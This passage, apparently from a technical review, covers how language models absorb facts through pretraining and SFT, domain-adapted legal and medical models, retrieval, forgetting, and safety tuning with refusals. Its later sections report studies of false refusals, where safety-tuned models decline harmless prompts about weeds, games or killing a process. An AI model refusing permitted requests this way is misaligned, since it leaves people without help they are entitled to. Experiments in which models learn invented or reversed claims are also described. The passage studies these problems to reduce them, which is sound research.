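A model can also memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. In a 2023 paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

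With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost without error but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, accuracy was 96.6 percent.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on only one version of each biography, the classifiers could hardly ever identify the employer just after the person's name, and could do so only at the word right before the employer. The model had linked the employer to everything that came before it, roughly as "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta", so a question that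 gives only the name lacks the other cues. When the biographies varied in wording and order, the classifiers could identify all six facts as soon as the name appeared, because the name was the only cue that every version shared.

Changing the order of sentences mattered at least as much as changing the words. Five rewordings in the same sentence order raised accuracy to 41 percent, while putting the same sentences in five different orders raised it to 70 percent. Statutes make poor training text in this respect, because a schedule lists its provisions in one fixed order and in official wording. A model trained only on the schedule might recite it but still fail to tell a tenant how long she has before she must leave.

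Fine-tuning afterwards did not fix the problem. Larger models also failed, even after more than a thousand passes through the biographies. Adding the questions about half of the people to pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6 percent, with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend rewriting important documents before pretraining and mixing questions into the pretraining data.

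Real base models may need less variety in the new text than these small models did, because they have already seen many subjects described in many ways. In the small models, varying the biographies of only some of the invented people also improved answers about the others. Variety still helps real base models, though. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B on rewritten versions of 200 Wikipedia passages, then asked it 974 questions about them without showing the passages. The model answered 58.2 percent correctly with 5 versions of each passage and 70.7 percent with 27. Some of these facts were probably in its pretraining text already, but that would not explain why more versions helped.

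Tang and colleagues produced the versions with seven fixed prompts, which asked for formats such as a list of key concepts, a case study, a conversation between two readers and a teacher's explanation. They instructed the model in each prompt to keep strictly to the source, since a rewriting model can otherwise add errors. They generated up to 3,200 versions per passage, which came to about 4,000 times the length of the originals. They found that generators trained with RL wrote useful text at small scale but became repetitive as they produced more.

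Some of the rewritten text consists of questions and answers, so a developer can train on it either as documents or as demonstrations. The number of different ways the fact is presented seems to matter more than which kind of training is used. The alternative, retrieval-augmented generation, is to leave the fact out of the weights and put a relevant document in the prompt. In the studies reviewed by *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025), retrieval worked better than continued pretraining, and fine-tuning on questions about recent news taught models little.

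### Group-balanced SFT

Even a well-worded demonstration may give the fact very little weight in the loss, because legal and medical answers surround a short fact with long standard text. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured this on 1,176 yes-or-no questions about American landlord and tenant law, chosen because the base model had no confident answer to them. Each target answer was "Yes" or "No", followed by a few words such as "See" and a citation of the statute. The citations averaged 16 tokens, so they took up 81 percent of the loss weight.

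Their method divides the tokens into groups by role and gives every group the same total weight:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t \in c}\ell_t$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $n_c$ is the number of tokens in group $c$, and $\ell_t$ is the ordinary SFT loss on token $t$. The inner sum divided by $n_c$ is the average loss within a group, and the formula then averages the groups. With three groups, the weights change as follows:

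| Group | Tokens | Share of weight, plain SFT | Share of weight, balanced | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1,176 | 5.1% | 33.3% | 6.5 times |
| Citation | 18,800 | 81.4% | 33.3% | 0.4 times |
| Other words | 3,117 | 13.5% | 33.3% | 2.5 times |

Heimann and Jacob scored the answers by AUC ("area under the curve"). They asked the model the same legal question about every state and ranked the states by the probability it gave to "Yes". AUC compares each state where "Yes" is correct with each state where it is not, and is the share of these pairs in which the first state ranks higher. Suppose the model gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 in two states where that is correct, and 0.6 and 0.3 in two where it is not. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A model with no information about individual states scores 0.5 on average, even if it tends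 to answer "Yes".

Citation recall is the share of questions for which the model ranks the correct citation above nine real citations from elsewhere. Guessing would give 0.1. The training data covered 25 jurisdictions (mostly states), and another 23 served as a held-out test. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B-Base:

| Training | AUC, trained states | AUC, held-out states | Citation recall, trained states | Citation recall, held-out states |
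|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.541 | 0.580 | 0.752 |
| Plain SFT | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.988 | 0.583 |
| Balanced by group | 0.760 | 0.603 | 0.983 | 0.600 |
| Answer tokens only | 0.768 | 0.578 | 0.379 | 0.355 |

Balancing more than doubled the gain in AUC on the trained states and made citations almost no worse. Masking everything except the answer did about as well on AUC but left the model worse at citations than before training, which would make it useless to a lawyer who has to cite the statute. AUC rose only slightly on held-out states, as one would expect if the model had mostly learned facts about particular states, since knowing Ohio law helps little with Texas law.

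In the last column, every method made the model worse at recognising citations from states outside the training data, and balancing the groups hardly reduced the damage. Learning one set of citations seems to have interfered with the model's recall of similar ones, much as learning about Bergadena interfered with recall of facts about Milan.

The size of the advantage also depends on the learning rate. At the start of training, the balanced loss produces updates about 2.6 times as large as plain SFT's. When Heimann and Jacob lowered the learning rate to compensate, the advantage in AUC fell from 0.108 to 0.027. But raising the learning rate for plain SFT did not close the gap. With the best learning rate for each method, balancing still led by 0.090, and this is the fairer comparison for a developer, who can tune both. The advantage remained on reworded questions, although both methods scored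 about 0.066 lower. It grew with model size, from nothing at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.108 at 9 billion.

Ranking the right answer first is much easier than writing it. In another experiment, the researchers changed the numbers in real eviction statutes, such as making a notice period thirty-seven days, and trained the model on the altered law. After balanced training, the model ranked the altered number above the real one 95 percent of the time, but wrote it only 19 percent of the time when it had to continue the text. With plain SFT, the figures were 91 and 5 percent. Heimann and Jacob suggest that more varied wording is the most promising remedy, since changing the weights cannot give the model new ways to reach a fact.

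The method depends on identifying which tokens hold the fact. On the yes-or-no questions, a model labeled the groups well enough to keep nearly all of the benefit. On the altered statutes, it often marked the wrong number, and the results were no better than plain SFT. Random groups did not help either.

### What a good domain example contains

The altered statutes also show why someone has to check each fact. A model can learn a false notice period just as well as a true one, and the loss doesn't measure which one is true. For the four months' notice under Ground 1A, the check should cover the source, the date the rule starts to apply, and the exceptions.

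The same fact should then appear in many different examples. A solicitor might ask for the notice period under Ground 1A, a tenant might ask what it means that her landlord is selling, and a landlord might ask which ground he can use. Swapping synonyms in one question would add much less, as the biographies suggest. The four months should sometimes come before the name of the ground and sometimes after it, so that the model does not need one to recall the other. It is also sensible to include some questions about neighbouring rules that the model already answers correctly, and to test others before and after training, because those are the facts the model is most likely to lose.

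If the field requires a full citation, the training answers should contain one, since training on the bare fact can destroy the model's ability to cite. But each added word of standard text reduces the share of the training loss that falls on the fact itself, such as "four months". A developer can keep the standard text short or, if the fact is easy to mark, balance the loss between the fact and the standard text.

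Some examples should show the model answering "I don't know", either because the prompt lacks a necessary detail, such as the type of tenancy, or because the model has not learned the fact. Examples of the second kind must match what the particular model has learned. If continued pretraining has since taught it the notice period, an old demonstration that answers "I don't know" will train it to withhold that fact. Developers therefore need to choose these examples after continued pretraining, by asking the model each question several times and seeing which ones it still gets wrong.

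## When domain adaptation improves on a general model

Writing good domain examples is worthwhile only if the resulting specialist model outperforms the general model a developer could have used instead. The apparent gain depends on the general model chosen for comparison. Comparing the specialist with a base model overstates the benefit of the medical or legal data, because any instruction tuning would have produced some of the same improvement. The general instruction-tuned model from the same family is a fairer baseline.

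Tanwar and colleagues report scores for both. They ran three families of models on ten medical tests, mostly multiple-choice exam questions, with these average scores:

| Family | Base model | General instruction-tuned model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5 | 69.5 | 72.4 (Aloe-Alpha) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 | 78.3 | 80.2 (Aloe-Beta) |
| Phi-3.5 | not released | 78.9 | 79.3 (MediPhi) |

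The medical model scored highest in every family, but for Qwen, the general instruction-tuned model achieved most of the same gain over the base model. Much of the medical models' remaining advantage comes from one test, BioRed, in which models classify how genes, diseases and chemicals in a research abstract relate to one another. Aloe-Alpha beat the general Llama model on it by 18.6 points. Without BioRed, the medical models lead their general counterparts by an average of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1 points. Judging by the possible scores, six of the other tests have only 11 to 31 questions each, so one question can change a score by up to nine points.

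On MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, the medical model did better than the general one in the Qwen family and worse in the other two families. Aloe-Alpha's written answers also shared fewer words with the reference answers than the general Llama model's did (0.24 against 0.32, out of 1), and scored the same as the untuned base model's.

### Older and newer medical models

Earlier evidence was more discouraging. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the models they were adapted from. At the time, developers often made such models by continuing pretraining on biomedical text. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did better in 26.7 percent of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7 percent. The rest were statistical ties.

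Newer specialist models do better. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 19 medical tests with checkable answers and ranked them by win rate, a weighted average of how often each model beats the others. Google's MedGemma 27B reached 0.502, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it is based on. The 4-billion-parameter version gained slightly more, from 0.321 to 0.378. The paper's text reports a clear gain for another specialist, AntAngelMed, over its general counterpart (0.552 against 0.517), but one of the paper's tables shows almost none (0.489 against 0.487).

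A domain-adapted model's lead can disappear when a new generation of general models comes out. On questions with checkable answers, Baichuan-M2 beat the model it was built on, Qwen2.5 32B, by 0.552 to 0.500, though part of that gain may come from its training to reason before answering. The newer general model Qwen3 30B-A3B then scored 0.559. Baichuan-M2 still did better on open-ended questions, where judge models grade written answers (0.476 against 0.413). Its larger successor, Baichuan-M3, also scored slightly below general Qwen3 on checkable answers but clearly above it on written ones.

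Warner and colleagues excluded older medical models as outdated, which partly explains why their results look so much better than Jeong's. Developers of recent specialist models also tend to combine several kinds of training, so these margins measure domain adaptation as a whole, not SFT alone. The gains do not extend to every medical skill. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared specialist models with their general counterparts on the critical appraisal of biomedical research. Only one pair differed significantly, and in that pair the general model, Qwen3-8B, did better.

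### A specialist that labelled too much as jargon

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found no clear gain from medical fine-tuning in one task testing medical vocabulary, where a gain seems likely. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on medical text. For each question, the model read a note from a patient's record and had to choose the right definition of a term from five options. The general model got 76.1 percent of 1,495 questions right and UltraMedical 74.1 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

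The other task was to decide whether a term in a note was jargon, meaning that a layperson would be unlikely to understand it. Half of the 2,990 examples were jargon. The general model scored 58.8 percent and the specialist 53.1, barely above guessing. The models gave different answers on 565 examples, and in 563 of those only the specialist answered "jargon". It even applied the label to "tablet" and "addiction". The specialist had mostly become quicker to call a term jargon, which is a different fault from knowing fewer terms.

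The specialist was also more overconfident. Where the two models disagreed, its scores for the two possible answers were, on average, nearly twice as far apart as the general model's. On both tasks, its high-probability answers were right less often than their probabilities implied. A clinician who relied on such a model's confidence would trust it too much when that confidence was high.

Keng and Sun traced part of the problem to a few components of the network. One of them helped the model choose correct definitions but also pushed it towards calling ordinary words jargon. When they adjusted how much each component contributed to the answer, without retraining the model, the specialist's score on the second task rose to 56.1 percent. The same procedure slightly lowered the general model's score.

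The study covers a single pair of models, and their training differed in more than its medical content. The researchers tried to train a controlled version, but the results were not good enough to use. The study is a good reason to test a specialist model before relying on it, but it does not show how often specialist models fail in this way.

### Putting the source in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation is the alternative to training facts into the weights. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. For a question about eviction, the collection might hold the current statutes and official guidance. If Parliament changes a notice period, the developer can replace a document without retraining the model.

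*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) measured how much a specialist model improves on a general one when both have sources. It had models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier ones. In the memory condition, the model was given only the title, broke it into smaller questions and answered them without sources. In the full-source condition, it was given the abstracts of all the earlier studies, typically about 11.

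They also tried realistic searches. For each smaller question, the system searched 25,000 abstracts, about nine-tenths of them irrelevant, by both shared words and similarity of meaning. A second model then reordered the results, and the top five or ten went into the prompt. Three judge models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5:

| What the model received | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | Specialist's lead |
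|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Top five search results per question | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Top ten search results per question | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| All the source abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Source abstracts with their claims reversed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Giving Gemma the sources helped it twice as much as medical training did. With the full set of abstracts, the medically trained model's lead fell to 0.14, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Human raters, who scored only 20 of the meta-analyses, found no significant difference between the two models with or without sources.

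Ha and colleagues conclude that improving retrieval is more promising than specialising the model. Their conclusion is best supported when the search finds all the relevant information. With five results per question, a more realistic setup, MedGemma kept about three-quarters of its lead, although the researchers did not report whether the remaining lead was significant. Medical knowledge may help a model fill in what the search missed.

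The last row of the table shows the main danger of retrieval. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, all seven model configurations repeated the false findings in their conclusions and scored lower than with only a title, and MedGemma's training did not protect it. A legal AI system that retrieves a repealed section 21 procedure could be just as wrong as a model that learned it in training, though the error is easier to find and correct in a document than in the weights.

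### What a specialist forgets

SFT on one field can also damage unrelated abilities. Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 school mathematics problems. The model's average on three mathematics tests rose from 38.3 to 54.9, while its average on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 63.4 to 48.9. Gemma 3 4B gained 12.6 points in mathematics and lost 6.8 in general ability. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger loss, averaging 33.2 points across several models, in general abilities such as following instructions and understanding other languages.

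Such losses also matter within the specialist model's own field, because real requests combine skills. In one benchmark from the second study, the model must solve a mathematics problem and write the solution entirely in lowercase. A model that has become better at mathematics but worse at following instructions can find the right answer and still fail.

Domain adaptation does not always damage a model's other abilities. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on questions about legal contracts. The model's average score on a small set of other contract tasks fell only slightly, from 91.9 percent to 91.7 or 90.9, depending on the training data. Those tasks were close to the training data, so they could not reveal a loss of unrelated skills such as arithmetic.

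Several groups have changed the SFT loss to reduce forgetting, with inconsistent results. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) weakens training on tokens where the model confidently predicts a different token. Ordinary medical SFT lowered the model's average on general tests from 86.1 to 81.3. The modified loss lowered it only to 84.5 and gave slightly better medical scores. But when Ki and colleagues tried the same method on mathematics, both of their models forgot slightly more than with ordinary SFT. A different modified loss almost eliminated forgetting in Llama but did little for Gemma.

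Their own solution keeps both the original model and the specialist. They found tokens in the training answers that the original got wrong and the specialist got right, then trained a small network, called a router, to detect such tokens from the original's internal state. For each token, the router chooses the original, the specialist or a blend. For Gemma, the combination scored 56.1 in mathematics, higher than the specialist, and 61.4 in general ability, higher than the original. The specialist was needed for only about a third of the tokens, but the developer has to keep both models in memory.

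### HuatuoGPT-3: teacher answers without an SFT stage

Developers of medical models often follow SFT with RL. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers could skip the SFT. They introduced a method called OnePO and compared it with the alternatives on one base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The training set had 20,000 medical tasks. Half were difficult multiple-choice questions, scored against the known answer. The other half were open-ended tasks that GPT-5 Chat had written from published case reports, each with a rubric listing points that a good answer should include or avoid.

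HealthBench, the main test, uses physicians' rubrics to grade written answers to health questions. Medbullets and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice exams. In the table, all methods that use teacher answers use the same ones, from the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2. The last row shows the general assistant that Qwen's developers made from the same model family.

| Training | HealthBench | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
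|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B-Base) | 22.1 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| SFT only | 36.8 | 56.6 | 17.2 |
| RL only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 64.5 | 63.5 | 22.5 |
| OnePO | 67.2 | 65.2 | 25.9 |
| General Qwen3-8B | 45.9 | 56.6 | 18.8 |

SFT alone greatly improved the base model but did not beat the general assistant on any of the three tests. However, RL did better on all three when it followed SFT. OnePO did better still, scoring 2.7 points higher on HealthBench than SFT followed by RL and 7.4 points higher than RL alone.

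HealthBench suits RL particularly well in this experiment. The open-ended training rewards copied its rubric format and came from a small grader trained on the judgements of GPT-4.1, which also grades HealthBench. SFT never used those rewards. On HealthBench Professional, which has a different grader and penalizes long answers, OnePO's lead over SFT followed by RL was only 1.3 points. OnePO also led on the exams, whose results do not depend on a grader.

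To test what each method learns from a teacher, Chen and colleagues invented a drug called AHA-Medicine. They asked the model to name the most powerful medicine of 2026, and the teacher's answer named the drug and described its supposed effects as fact. The model earned half a point for repeating the teacher's claims and a full point for recognising that the drug was fictitious.

RL alone never produced the name, since nothing in its training mentioned it. SFT followed by RL soon learned to repeat the claim but stayed at half a point. SFT had taught the model the new "fact", true or not, and the RL stage did not get it past imitation. The researchers think SFT had left the model's answers too uniform for RL to find a better one. OnePO also learned the claim, then went on to earn the full point. The experiment used one question and one invented fact. Its designers knew the fact was false,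 so they could reward the model for rejecting it, but developers often don't know what a real teacher has got wrong.

OnePO treats teacher answers as temporary. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and each receives a reward. If the teacher's answer scores higher than all eight, it replaces one of them at random. Otherwise, the method discards ("retires") it. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average.

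Simply adding teacher answers to RL hardly worked in the invented-drug test. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to a token in the teacher's answer, and $A$ the answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward exceeds the group's average. SFT and ordinary mixed RL change the weights in proportion to

$$\text{SFT: } \nabla \log \pi \qquad\qquad \text{mixed RL: } A\,\pi\,\nabla \log \pi$$

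The extra $\pi$ makes learning very slow for unfamiliar words. For a token with a probability of 0.001, this factor makes the RL update a thousand times weaker. OnePO removes the factor when a token in a well-scored teacher answer has a probability below 0.1, leaving $A\,\nabla \log \pi$. In the invented-drug test, the average probability of the tokens in the drug's name rose from about 0.1 percent to 99 percent in eight training steps.

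That early update is the SFT update multiplied by the answer's advantage. Chen and colleagues call their method "RL-only", and it has no separate SFT stage, but the model still begins by learning from demonstrations. Dropping the demonstrations later in training is just as important. With GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, OnePO scored 65.4 on HealthBench, but only 52.7 when it kept every teacher answer to the end. The lower score is close to the teacher's own 51.9 and worse than the score without a teacher.

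The methods ranked in the same order in a smaller test in law. With Qwen3-4B-Base and 10,000 legal multiple-choice questions, LawBench scores were 60.8 for RL alone, 64.5 for SFT followed by RL and 67.4 for OnePO.

The team then applied OnePO to newer models with more data. On HealthBench Professional, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 71.4, compared with 33.3 for the general Qwen model it started from and 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. On MedXpertQA, GPT-6 Astra led it by 64.4 to 48.1. A small specialized model can thus write answers that meet physicians' criteria better than a frontier model's, yet do much worse on the hardest exam questions.

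### When domain SFT pays

Domain SFT is best suited to a narrow task that a system repeats many times. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) tested models on assigning standard diagnosis codes to patients' notes. Fine-tuned medical models with 7 and 8 billion parameters beat ChatGPT, the best general model in the comparison, on every measure, with the largest gains on rare diagnoses. They were also much cheaper to run, since running GPT-5 once on the 1,514 test notes cost more than $40. The general models had not been trained on the task, so the result mainly supports training on examples of the task itself.

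Once a developer has such examples, starting from a medical model may add little. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compared three medical models with general counterparts after fine-tuning them all to pick out clinical terms in Japanese text. One medical model did slightly better than its counterpart in all three training runs, and another did slightly worse. In the third pair, the better model varied from run to run.

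For broader use, SFT makes more sense when the necessary documents are hard to find or too long for the prompt, or when the system has to run on a small local model. SFT is a weaker choice when a larger general model is available. Doll and colleagues found that their German medical models narrowed the gap to the next larger general model, but only two of the eight scored higher than their own starting model on a German version of HealthBench. Newer general models can also overtake a specialized one. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), even the weakest of the newer general models beat BioMistral, an older medical model adapted mainly on English text, on three of four German medical tests.

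If a field has a reliable way to score answers, the HuatuoGPT-3 results favour using demonstrations to start RL over stopping at SFT. Without such a method, SFT may be the only practical way to train the behaviour. Either way, a developer should first give a current general model the same documents and a few worked examples, and train a specialist only if that falls short. The specialist then has to beat this setup on real requests from the field. The developer should also compare its scores on ordinary tasks before and after training to see whether it got worse at them.

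## Safety tuning with refusals

Instruction tuning and domain adaptation mostly train a model to do what the prompt asks. Over thousands of demonstrations, the model learns to comply with requests in general, and the loss does not distinguish a request for a recipe from a request for help with a burglary. Pretraining text describes many crimes and contains a lot of hateful writing, so the model has often already learned what it needs to comply with harmful requests.

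In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca's data alone, gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. The same model gave safer answers when they rephrased hateful instructions as questions about its opinion. It could disagree with a hateful claim when asked whether the claim was true, but it wrote an argument for the claim when told to. The model could therefore already express the acceptable view, but its training had not taught it to refuse instructions that contradicted that view.

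Safety examples teach the model the missing behaviour, which is refusing a request. But the model also has to learn which requests to refuse, and training on harmful requests alone cannot teach it when not to refuse.

### The first few hundred safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues tested how many safety examples a model needs. They took 2,000 questions from a public dataset in which hired workers had tried to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote safe answers, most of them refusals, and reworded the questions as instructions. The team then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 Alpaca demonstrations and used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

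A separate model, trained on human ratings of harmfulness, scored the answers. Harmfulness started to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The paper recommends about 3 percent of the training data, or a few hundred examples. LIMA was trained on only 13 safety examples, which may be one reason it still helped with some malicious requests.

Adding safety examples did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities. LLaMA 7B scored 77.2 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, with no safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000. With ChatGPT as the judge, the model's ordinary answers beat those of text-davinci-003 about as often with the safety examples as without them.

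What the models learned, though, depended partly on how the training prompts were phrased. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I ...?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to ...") more often than models trained on such instructions did.

Safety training also affected how the model answered harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds, and the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of them. Refusing a harmless request in this way is called a false refusal. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts with alarming words. The test was small, but it suggests that the right number of safety examples falls within a fairly narrow range, since 1,000 may be enough for safety and 2,000 already cause many false refusals.

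### Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes

Counting refusals of harmful prompts cannot show whether a model also refuses harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes both 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful questions made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

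The harmless questions resemble harmful ones in ten ways, with 25 questions for each. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning, such as "coke" for the soft drink. Others use a figure of speech ("killing time"), a harmless target (weeds), or a setting such as a video game. The remaining types are requests for definitions, questions about historical events, questions about the private details of public bodies or fictional characters, and nonsensical questions about discrimination.

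Three of the researchers read the answers and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes answers that first refuse and then help anyway. These are the refusal rates in percent, with full refusals before the plus sign and partial ones after it:

| Model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat, original system prompt | 38 + 21.6 | 99.5 + 0.5 |
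| Llama 2 70B chat, no system prompt | 14 + 15.6 | 97.5 + 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8 + 0.8 | 23.5 + 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6 + 9.2 | 87.5 + 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2 | 97.5 + 2 |

Mistral rarely refused the harmless prompts, but it fully complied with 64 percent of the harmful ones. Llama 2 refused too many harmless prompts. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in games, sports and other safe contexts, even though its answers mostly acknowledged the context. GPT-4 did best overall, and most of its false refusals were in response to questions about private details of fictional characters.

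Röttger and colleagues think the likely cause of false refusals is lexical overfitting, where the model reacts to particular words instead of the whole sentence. If "killing" nearly always comes before a refusal in the training data, the model can usually predict the right response from that word alone. The researchers could not check this because neither Meta nor Mistral had published its training data. The models they tested are now old. XSTest can reveal a real weakness, but it consists of single short questions in English, so a good score does not rule out false refusals in longer conversations.

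### Why refusals spread

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment on newer models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, using 20,000 Alpaca demonstrations and 1,000 refusals as training data. As training went on, the models refused a growing share of both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resembled them.

They explain this with a formula for how one training step affects other prompts. Suppose the step trains the model to give the refusal $y$ to a harmful prompt $x$. The change in the probability of the same refusal for another prompt $x'$ is then roughly

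$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K$ measures how far the same changes to the weights affect the model's output on both prompts. If $K$ is close to zero, the lesson stays with prompt $x$. If it is large, $x'$ gets much of the same push, whatever $x'$ means. The comparison between subjects in Kaplan and colleagues' account of forgotten facts works in the same way: there, teaching a model where Bergadena is also shifted its answer about Milan.

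Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for 25 prompts of each kind, using only the first token of the answer. Between harmful prompts and their lookalikes, $K$ was high throughout training, so ordinary SFT was teaching the model to refuse without teaching it to distinguish the two. The probability of a refusal rose to about 10 percent during training even for an ordinary question about hurricanes, though the model still answered it.

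### Taking the refusal out of the answer

The studies discussed so far varied the number of safety examples or the choice of prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the prompts fixed and changed the answers. They drew 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, where most answers start with a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), followed by a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request.

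A language model edited the answers into several versions, changing as little else as possible. One version kept both the refusal statement and the rationale, another kept only the statement, and another kept only the rationale. The rationale also had two variants, one specific to the request and one generic. For a request about counterfeiting, the specific rationale begins by stating that counterfeiting money is illegal, while the generic one states only that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

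Training combined each set of 256 safety examples with the same 1,024 general demonstrations from Alpaca. Safety examples therefore made up a fifth of the data, compared with 3 percent in the earlier work, which probably helps explain why the false refusals below are so common. All four starting models were base models, so no earlier safety tuning could affect the results.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. Higher is better for XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and lower is better for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful requests.

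| Safety answers in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Generic rationale | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Request-specific rationale | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

For one model, removing a stock sentence from 256 training answers raised compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 39 to 71 percent, and naming the request in the rationale raised it to 80 percent. The other three models complied with 37–49 percent of these prompts when the answers had both the stock sentence and the rationale, 65–75 percent with the rationale alone, and 72–83 percent when the rationale named the request.

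The model trained on rationales still turns down harmful requests, but without the stock refusal phrase. When asked how to destroy a house, it answers that doing so is illegal and could kill people, and suggests professional help for problems with the building. It gives the steps when asked how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on both parts apologises in response to both questions.

The judge for the harmless prompts counted an answer as compliant only if it did what the user had asked, so an apology followed by general tips did not pass. Its decisions closely matched those of human raters.

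Safety fell slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with the harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts rose from 2 to 6 percent with the rationale alone. On Mistral 7B, it rose from 0 to 6 percent with the rationale alone and to 8 percent with the request-specific version. When GPT-5.1 judged the same experiment, most of the increases shrank to one or two percentage points, and some disappeared. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, which seems fair for research models, but a few extra harmful answers per hundred attempts would still matter to a developer with millions of users.

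Training on explanations appears to make the model safer on four tests that include adversarially worded requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with an average of 25 percent of harmful prompts after training on refusals alone, 21 percent after training on refusals with explanations, and 20 percent after training on explanations alone. The figures for Mistral were 27, 16 and 15 percent. On these results, a developer who could keep only one part of the answer should keep the explanation.

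### What the stock sentence does

Answer length does not explain the difference. Cutting each rationale to its first sentence made it about as long as a bare refusal, but the models kept most of their advantage.

Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts when the refusal statement came at the start of the answer, 58 percent when the same statement came in the middle, and 60 percent when it came at the end. This is plausibly because a model writes from left to right. When every safety answer opens with "I'm sorry", the model has to choose between apologising and helping before it has written anything about the request, and it can easily base that choice on an alarming word in the prompt. An answer that opens with "Counterfeiting money" makes the model use the content of the prompt from the first word.

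The repetition matters more than the apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", a friendly phrase unrelated to refusing, in front of every rationale, compliance with harmless prompts fell from 71 percent to 44, nearly as low as with the apology. Apparently, any fixed opening that appears only in the safety answers can come to trigger refusals. Replacing the single apology with 15 differently worded ones raised compliance from 39 percent to 55.

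They also looked for the words that most influenced the model's first token, and classified these words by hand for 79 harmless XSTest prompts. After training on rationales alone, the influential words were meaningful in 78 cases. After training on both parts, they were meaningful in only 7 cases, risky-sounding in 48, and without useful content in 24.

In a more direct test, they added the refusal statement only to answers whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and left the rest as rationales. They did this separately for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", then tried 50 harmless questions containing each word. The results for "shoot" are good evidence of a link between a word and a refusal. Compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88 percent to 72 when "shoot" was the chosen word, but stayed at 88 to 90 percent in the other four models.

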